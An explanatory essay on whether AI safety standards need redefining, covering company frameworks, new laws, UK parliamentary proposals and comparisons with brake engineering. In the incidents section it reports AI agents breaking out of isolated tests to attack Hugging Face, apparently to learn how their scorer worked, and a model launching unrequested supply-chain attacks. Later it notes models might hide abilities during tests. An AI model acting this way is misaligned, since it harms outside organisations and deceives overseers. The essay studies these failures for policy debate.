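# Whether AI safety measures need redefining, and what an adequate safety standard would have to specify

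## What a safety standard is and what AI developers do now

A safety standard is a stated requirement for how safe something must be. A complete one specifies what it covers, what people must achieve, how to test for it, who judges the result and what happens after a failure. Aviation and nuclear power have had such standards for decades. General-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, has had something comparable only since 2023, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time) publish documents on how they will assess and limit severe risks. The titles vary by company, but the general term is safety framework. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have since attached legal duties to these frameworks.

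The arrangement became publicly disputed in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published a month later, justified stronger safeguards by citing the break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have a critical level of cyberattack ability.

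### The vocabulary of risk

A backyard swimming pool illustrates the basic terms. The pool is a hazard, something that can cause harm, in this case a child drowning. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so the same hazard carries more risk beside a kindergarten than on an empty island. A fence with a self-latching gate is a safeguard, a measure that lowers the risk. The risk that remains with the fence up is called residual risk, and it exists because guests prop gates open and some four-year-olds climb.

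Residual risk is almost never zero. The owner could eliminate it by filling in the pool, but that would mean giving up the pool. Somebody therefore has to decide how much residual risk to tolerate, and that level is the acceptable risk.

The terms carry over to AI with little change. A model's ability to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon is a hazard, and an attack with that weapon is the harm. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers, checks on who may use the model, and measures to prevent theft of the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. Residual risk is the risk that remains with these safeguards in place.

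### What a standard has to settle

Suppose a town wants a rule on pool fences. It has to say which pools the rule covers, including whether inflatable ones count. It has to set a level, either by prescribing a measure, such as a fence of a certain height, or by prescribing an outcome, such as that no small child can get in unaided, and leaving the means to the owner. It needs a test, such as measuring the fence or checking whether a child can get past it. It must decide what evidence the owner has to provide, such as a photograph or a signed certificate, and whether that evidence is judged by the owner, an inspector the owner pays, or the town. Finally, it must set a consequence for failure, such as a letter, a fine or an order to drain the pool, because without one the rule is only advice.

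For frontier AI the town's questions become these:

- Which companies and models does the standard cover, and does it reach internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company, often before any public release?
- How much risk may remain?
- Which evaluations, or tests of what a model can do or tends to do, count?
- Does the developer owe test results only, or a full argument that the system is safe enough?
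- Is the judge the developer, an outside assessor or a government?
- Does failure delay a release, stop training or bring a penalty?

### How company frameworks work

Most company frameworks have an if-then form. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its survey of practice, *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, lays out the usual sequence.

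It starts with threat modelling. Staff and outside experts map how someone could get from access to the model to a catastrophe, and what the model would have to contribute along the way. From that map the developer derives a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. The developer then evaluates the model. If the model falls short of the threshold, ordinary safeguards are enough. If it reaches the threshold, the developer assesses whether, with added safeguards, the residual risk is low enough to release the model or train it further. If it isn't, the developer strengthens the safeguards, restricts access or halts. The Forum favours this design because developers need not build protections early against abilities that no model yet has, but have decided in advance what will trigger those protections.

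Developers reserve these procedures for a short list of risks. The Forum looks for cases where AI enables more than existing tools such as search engines do, where there is a credible path to severe, large-scale harm, and where that harm could be sudden or irreversible. In practice, the list has covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour, including AI that automates AI research.

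Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original terms: each capability level had required safeguards, and Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the ninth version, took effect on July 8 and has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for novel kinds. The third concerns AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could sabotage its work. The fourth concerns AI that automates research or dramatically speeds it up. For each threshold, Anthropic separately lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it declines to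 promise the industry-wide measures on its own. Its reason is a collective action problem: if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development.

Under the industry column, a developer should give a "strong argument" that the harm in question will not become significantly more likely. The column suggests what that argument would probably need but seldom prescribes particular controls. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic itself plans to maintain safeguards it already runs, including automated filters on what users ask and what the model answers, controls on which trusted users may bypass those filters, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them.

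Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the research-automation threshold. The first is when it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It would then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It would then delay until its safeguards match or exceed theirs. In other situations, it may choose to pause, and writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

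The evidence goes into a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the publicly deployed models and some internal ones, estimates the risk left over after safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of outside reviewers. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose the risk anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Outside review is required when a report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the conclusions.

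One such review, published in November, was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic concluded that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expects from future models, according to a securities filing of November 10 quoted in Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In a document dated November 9, Anthropic had assessed its newest released model as below the threshold and called that assessment uncertain.

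Version 2 of **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework**, excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at "High" significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at "Critical" opens a route to harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

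The upper rule came into use on September 1, 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework may soon change, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, two weeks before the announcement, that OpenAI was rewriting it.

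OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, to meet its safety standards.

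**Google DeepMind.** The Frontier Safety Framework was at Version 3.0 at the time of METR's December 2025 comparison. Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimum set of abilities a model would need for one of them to occur. The levels fall into three groups: misuse by people, machine-learning research, and misalignment, where the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. The misuse group includes harmful manipulation, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic listed among its covered threats at that time.

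### What twelve frameworks have in common

In that December comparison METR took the published policies of twelve developers and looked for nine elements.

| Element | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Accountability measures | 12 | none |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | none |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
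| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Evaluations that aim to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all nine elements. The count records only whether an element is present, so two policies counted as having "accountability" can contain quite different measures. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced two months later, and the policy now in force has a weaker commitment on halting. Elsewhere, the counts had risen since METR's March 2025 edition, in which ten policies had accountability measures and seven had conditions for halting development. According to a footnote in that edition, the policies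 aim to keep risk at an acceptable level, but there is no consensus on what that level is.

### Laws, technical standards, codes and frameworks

A safety standard can be set out in four kinds of document, which differ in who writes them and whom they bind. A legislature passes a law, which binds everyone within its scope. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, writes a technical standard, which gives specifics; for the pool, these would be the height of the fence, the width of the gaps and how to measure both. Following a technical standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A code of practice falls between a law and a technical standard. It explains how to meet a broader duty, and a company that follows it can more easily show that it complies. A company framework is written by the developer, who can also rewrite it.

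Company safety frameworks came before the European, Californian and New York rules, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for those rules.

**The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice.** The Act is a law whose duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider must supply documentation, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out these duties in more detail. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, apply it to its models and report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them. One measure, quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic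 risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

**California's SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025 and gives company frameworks legal force. Large frontier developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. It must include the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but they choose those thresholds themselves. The law also requires developers to publish information about new frontier models when they release them and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning.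 Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain the means to check their claims. The evidence is meant to inform later and possibly firmer rules.

**New York's RAISE Act.** Ziosi notes that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's version, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, in December 2025. According to her office's summary at the time, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to an April 2026 summary of the final text on Mondaq, a legal news service.

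## The case for and against redefining AI safety measures

Dissatisfaction with present AI safety measures comes from the company frameworks, which commit developers to surprisingly little, and from a run of incidents in 2026 while those frameworks were in force. People who accept this evidence still disagree about the remedy. Some want legislatures to define safety, and some would leave it to developers. Others think nobody yet knows enough to set a standard, or that the most dangerous systems should be illegal whatever standard they meet.

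### What the frameworks commit companies to

METR's comparison only counted elements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks in more detail, scoring each against 65 weighted criteria. It includes a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management.

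The criteria adapt long-standing practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance, and fall into four groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and how it measures whether it has stayed within that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks.

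Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A hypothetical company that matched the best score any company earned on each criterion would score 54%, a figure called the "peer ceiling".

| Group of criteria | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

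All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many thresholds use words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Most scored near zero on committing to look for dangers that nobody has listed yet. For loss of control, where an AI system escapes its operators' direction, they typically described research they hoped to do. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

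Most companies' frameworks also use noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for big decisions like pausing development. A company that says it may consider a pause if a model crosses some threshold can keep that promise by briefly considering one and then carrying on. This wording matters more now that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

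The scores have several limitations. The researchers graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They checked whether a commitment was present and did not try to grade its quality. They acknowledge that the scoring takes judgement and that low marks may be natural in a field this young. The criteria build on an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study, and a company with a different idea of good risk management loses marks. Several frameworks have also changed since they were graded.

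The 18% figure does not measure danger. The 54% figure is harder to dismiss, because each practice it includes is one that at least one company has already committed to.

### Three incidents

The Hugging Face break-in grew out of a cyber evaluation. According to METR's August 2026 investigation, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, according to its technical report.

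This incident suggests that the frameworks rest on a wrong assumption about where harm arises. The usual if-then design puts its main checkpoint before release, but these agents did their damage during a developer's testing programme. OpenAI's rule on safeguards during development did not yet apply, because the company placed no model at the Critical threshold until September. The incident also involved a failed control, since the agents were supposed to be isolated.

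On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's July report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Preventing this did not require a new definition of safety, because it was already obvious that a practice attack should stay off other people's networks. A better threshold would not have stopped the breaches, but a second person checking the configuration might have.

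The third case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In September it reported on simulated trials of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust, against targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's report, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

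No rule covered this case. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, so a model that can attack a supply chain on request and one that does so unprompted may fall into the same category. The targets were simulated and the filters were off, so 29.2% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. But a capability threshold alone can miss a change like the jump between the two models.

Defenders of the current arrangement can accept all of this and still oppose new laws. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, though no statute required it to. The dispute is over whether companies make such fixes before or after harm occurs, and who would notice if a company never made them.

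### Defining safety in law

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has the longest list of fixes. The committee's eleven members come from three parties. They began on October 13 by hearing former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put that evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

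The hearings established that each company applies its own thresholds and judges its own systems against them, according to a summary of the report by SCL, a British technology-law society. The developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but this is true almost by definition, because each company decides what unsafe means. The former employees described commercial pressure, contract terms and financial disincentives that discourage staff from speaking up.

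The Committee found ten gaps in British safeguards:

1. The law does not define unacceptable harms or set risk thresholds.
2. No public body has a legal right of access to models. AISI tests what companies agree to show it.
3. Nobody independent has to verify a developer's safety claims.
4. Controls on training, testing, internal deployment and containment are too weak.
5. Developers of high-risk systems need not produce independently scrutinised safety evidence before deployment.
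6. They need not report incidents or near misses.
7. The government lacks the power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment.
8. Safeguards are too thin where a release is irreversible, as with open weights, the published model parameters that anyone can download and keep.
9. Liability is unclear, and injured people lack good routes to redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

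To close these gaps, the MPs want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

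The proposal would change the meaning of "safe" most by dividing up three jobs that a developer now does alone. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result.

The Committee accepts that a statute would not be enough. It wants five approaches working together: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It also concedes that American and Chinese firms build most of the advanced models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it would find it much harder to pause a training run in California and could not recall open weights from everyone who has copied them.

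Another group of parliamentarians wants to redefine safety in a different direction. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) covers deepfake sexual images, discriminatory profiling of prisoners, and workers flagged for discipline without reasonable cause, none of which is on the frameworks' usual short list of catastrophes. The committee found British law "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate it, and objects that large developers can push liability onto the often weaker organisations that deploy their systems. A law could close all ten gaps the other committee identified for biological weapons and still leave these prisoners, workers and deepfake victims without a remedy, unless its definition of harm covered them.

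The best-known American proposal comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued in September that companies must slow how fast they improve AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. The sequel of November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), offers an early outline of legislation built on five principles. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out what each principle would require of companies at or near the frontier.

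- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess risks before general release, and also when it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would disclose serious incidents publicly.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or a third party the government has licensed, would test and audit. If a model posed unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, its training or its internal use through a defined procedure.
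- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would get access close to an employee's, so that they could check how safeguards work in practice.
- **A speed limit.** After a large jump in ability, a company would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using the new model to make the next generation more capable, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- **Pacing by capability.** Past a certain level of ability, a model would have to meet matching safety and security standards, or the authorities could stop its training or deployment.

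The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own code, design and training, and builds its successors, with no human involved. The wait would give human researchers time to find out what the new model is like before it starts shaping the next one. Anthropic is trying its own version, with a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require, though he said the company's wait could grow.

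Amodei wants federal law to serve mostly as a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants existing liability law left unchanged, so that a company that followed every rule but failed to take reasonable care would still be liable for the damage.

His five principles and the Committee's ten gaps overlap a good deal. Both would cover training and internal use, where the Hugging Face agents did their damage, and both would let a public authority say no. His speed limit has no counterpart among the gaps. The Committee lists whistleblowers and open weights as separate gaps.

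Zvi Mowshowitz, writing at thezvi, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify one that a determined company couldn't game. Anthropic already keeps both a compliance framework written for California's SB 53 and its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which he thinks shows that the company will submit one thing for the law and another "for real". He also thinks that a legal duty to test models before release adds little unless a bad result has consequences, because the major developers already do such testing. He praises the voluntary commitment to embedded evaluators but thinks the promise of employee-like access has not entirely survived, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

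These objections apply more to weak drafting than to law itself. The Committee's regulator and Amodei's second and fifth principles include a power to stop, the consequence Mowshowitz finds missing. But officials might not use it against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The source of the proposals is also a problem. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes Amodei as asking Congress to impose his own proposed rules on every frontier developer. The proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused his company of regulatory capture, meaning bending the rules to its own advantage. A law requiring embedded evaluators would certainly cost less for a company that already has them than for its rivals. That is a reason to have someone else write the details, but it isn't evidence that the principle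 is wrong.

### Leaving safety to developers

The White House has chosen to leave safety mostly to the AI companies, apart from a voluntary accord with several of them. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and treats winning the AI race against China as a top national priority. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the annual budget of the American counterpart to Britain's AISI at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

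This position has a serious argument behind it. The developers know the most about their models, and they can rewrite a framework in weeks, where a legislature needs years. A rule that slows American companies has no effect on Chinese ones. Companies also sometimes choose caution voluntarily, even at a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It says it will wait longer if the improvements fall short.

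Amodei's "Race to the Top" is the best account of why competition might help. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can exert the same pressure.

But Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The scores give his doubt some support. If competition reliably spread good practice, the median framework would score close to the peer ceiling, but it scores a third of that. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification, and Anthropic has since dropped its original pledge to pause. Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, so they could all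 become riskier together without breaking any commitment.

Mowshowitz raises a more fundamental objection, that a race to the top only helps if the leading standard is high enough, and he considers Anthropic's "woefully inadequate". On that view, Anthropic speeds up a dangerous race in exchange for safety practices that would not make it safe.

The China argument is the hardest to settle because it depends on how large the American lead is. Amodei believes that the lead leaves room for reasonable precautions and that export controls can slow China. If he is wrong about the lead, the precautions are more likely to let China catch up. Even so, the argument works best against rules that slow all AI development, and it is weak against a rule that makes companies check whether a cyber evaluation can reach the open internet.

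Trump's remark also shows what happens when a government keeps the power to intervene but publishes no standard. Even if a president deciding case by case decides well, developers could not know in advance what would pass, and outsiders would have nothing to check the decision against. The Committee argues that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and what right there is to challenge them, but under a system of personal judgement they would know only who sets the limits.

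### Waiting until the science is ready

One can think company frameworks are weak and still oppose a fixed legal standard. One argument is that researchers are still working out how to measure the risk from a model, so if a legislature writes today's test into law, companies will optimise for it long after better tests exist. Another is that people learn what a technology does by using it, so it is better to release models early, while they are relatively weak, watch what goes wrong, and adjust. A third is that the officials who would have to write and enforce the standard mostly lack the staff to do it.

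The evidence supports parts of this argument. The peer ceiling is lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, at 39%. Even a hypothetical company that combined every company's best practices would lack a good method for estimating its risk, and the researchers suggest that such methods may still need developing. The Committee warns that the British government can't manage AI safety unless it can assemble people with the right skills, even though AISI is among the best-equipped bodies of its kind. An American regulator with a budget of $10 million a year would depend heavily on the companies it regulated.

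Stelling and colleagues give several reasons why developers may not be able to make AI safe by releasing it and investigating each accident, as aviation did. Some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, could be global or irreversible, leaving no chance to try again. Abilities can improve quickly and unpredictably, before safeguards are ready. A capable system might also hide its abilities during tests, in which case an early period without accidents would be misleading. The Hugging Face episode shows that delaying release does not protect anyone from accidents during testing.

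Releasing a model early and fixing problems through trial and error looks sensible when the harms are small, visible and reversible, as when a chatbot gives bad tax advice. It is a poor approach for a model that helps someone make a pathogen. It also suits open-weight models poorly, because correcting a problem requires taking back what was released, and weights can't be recalled once others have downloaded them.

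Some areas of AI safety are more mature than others. The peer ceiling for governance is 75%, against a median of 20%, and the researchers think this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries. Appointing a risk officer, setting up internal audit and writing down who can veto a launch require no new science. The case for waiting is therefore strong when applied to a law that sets a numerical limit on risk, but rather weak when applied to one that makes companies keep records, report accidents and let inspectors in. The Committee accepts part of the argument, saying that regulation must become more flexible to keep pace with the technology.

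Anyone who argues for waiting also needs to say what would end the wait. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American legislation has largely stalled, though Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders have joined calls for a bill. If developers' abilities grow faster than officials' expertise, the standard will look more premature every year.

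### Banning the most powerful systems

All of these positions depend on the premise that a good enough standard could make frontier AI safe enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar reject that premise for the most powerful systems. Their bill would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar responded to Amodei's essay within hours, saying, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

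Inspectors can certify a bridge by testing it because a bridge behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected. An AI system more capable than its inspectors might recognise the test, behave well until it was over, and argue persuasively for its own release. If so, better audits would produce more convincing paperwork but no better evidence that the system is safe.

The premise has some official support. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told MPs that AISI believes, without being certain, that AI abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 10 Downing Street announcement, calls for international agreement on keeping humans in control, reporting risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham would require a standard to secure human control, whereas Sanders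 and Casar would forbid building anything for which it can't be secured.

Amodei considers stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop".

Mowshowitz challenges each of these points. The worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause by one country or one company, so he asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that bound everybody. If Amodei would, the obstacle is verification and diplomacy. If not, his case rests on the benefits of AI and his confidence that it can be built safely, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that confidence in the essay. He also asks how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong in time to keep its promise to stop.

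That last question is a strong one, because the promise depends on the same tests and arguments that the ban's supporters distrust. But a ban does nothing about systems below its threshold, so its supporters would still need ordinary safety rules for those systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to be superintelligent, and neither does a model that helps a criminal write malware.

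A ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control" also needs a definition, and writing one involves the same choices as writing a safety standard. A legislature has to say how powerful is too powerful, which tests would show it, who runs them, and at what point in training a developer must stop. It also has to set the limit below the point where people lose control, with a margin for error in the tests, because a law that applied only after that point would be too late.

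## Why safety is hard to define for a general-purpose system

Engineers in older industries make these same choices through a routine that starts by defining safety and works well when a product has a known job. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines safety as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a harmful way, usually to protect lives, nature or property. This is different from the system doing what its makers want, because even a well-meant system can cause harm while working as intended. A self-driving car, for example, may reach its destination but hit a cyclist on the way. Khlaaf thinks AI developers confuse the two when they treat alignment, meaning that a system's goals match human values, as if it were safety.

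### How engineers make a brake safe

The usual safety standard for car electronics is ISO 26262. Its part on early design, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), adapts a more general standard, IEC 61508, to road vehicles. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), written for the American road safety regulator, applies ISO 26262 to an ordinary brake with antilock and stability control.

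They first drew a boundary that excluded regenerative brakes and purely electronic brakes. They also assumed a competent driver, so they considered whether the driver sees a need to brake, but not why.

Next they listed 23 functions of the brake and checked each against a set of guidewords, such as "more than intended" and "locked". For antilock braking, "more than intended" means the system releases too much pressure, so the car slows too little. "Locked" means the pressure stays on after the braking request ends, so the car slows when it shouldn't. They identified 171 possible malfunctions this way and, by combining these results with a second method, nine hazards for the vehicle as a whole.

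The engineers then rated each hazard on how badly it could hurt someone, how often a car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver can keep control. The rating is an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards in a category below A need only ordinary quality management. In *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?*, the car-parts supplier Aptiv gives two examples. A speedometer that goes blank at start-up could fall into the lowest category, because the driver will notice and can drive carefully. Brakes that fail at high speed could get a D. Becker and colleagues derived eight safety goals from their nine hazards, and 198 detailed requirements from those goals.

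The level also determines how much failure engineers will tolerate. In the general scheme Khlaaf describes, each level corresponds to a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safety function fails when it is needed. Engineers can measure this for a valve that wears out. Software fails because of design flaws rather than wear, and it keeps failing under the same conditions until someone changes the design. Developers therefore use stricter design and testing methods as the level rises, and rely on those methods to make failure rare enough.

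### The same steps for a general-purpose model

A brake has one function, but a general-purpose model might be used both to draft a will and to debug a water company's software. Khlaaf argues that without a defined range of uses, assessing such a model's safety is intractable, because each application brings its own risks. The developer also can't assume a competent user, as a brake designer might assume a competent driver, and has to allow for careless and hostile users, often with the same product.

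The list of hazards depends on a list of functions. Brake designers can write that list because they designed the functions. AI developers train a model and then find out what it can do, sometimes from its users after release. Khlaaf writes that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Even with a complete list of functions, the guidewords would miss many harms, because a model can cause harm without malfunctioning, for example by writing a flawless scam email. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions and excludes a system's normal performance.

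Rating the hazards is no easier. An error can do more harm in a prescription than in a poem, so its severity depends on how the system is used. The controllability score assumes that the driver notices when something is wrong. OpenAI needed a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and a similar delay in noticing a brake failure would mean a poor controllability score.

The tolerable failure rate is also hard to specify. Khlaaf argues that nobody can quantify a model's failures as engineers do for a control system, because a model can fail in new ways and can behave differently from one run to the next. Many of the methods that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, do not apply to models either. And a failure rate always depends on the set of uses it covers, which for a model changes whenever someone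 thinks of a new one.

Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their list of brake malfunctions is not exhaustive and depends on the analysts' judgement. Anything they missed would still be a way for a car to brake badly, whereas a similar list for a general-purpose model could omit almost any kind of failure.

### Whether a model can be safe by itself

It may be a mistake to look for safety in the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model, so a safety question usually can't be answered until someone specifies the setting.

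Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email that might mention a deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees. A developer who wanted a model that couldn't write phishing emails would need one that refused to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in biology, where most of a terrorist's questions would be ordinary ones about laboratory work. A model that refused to write anything false would still be useful to propagandists. They cite research in which true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

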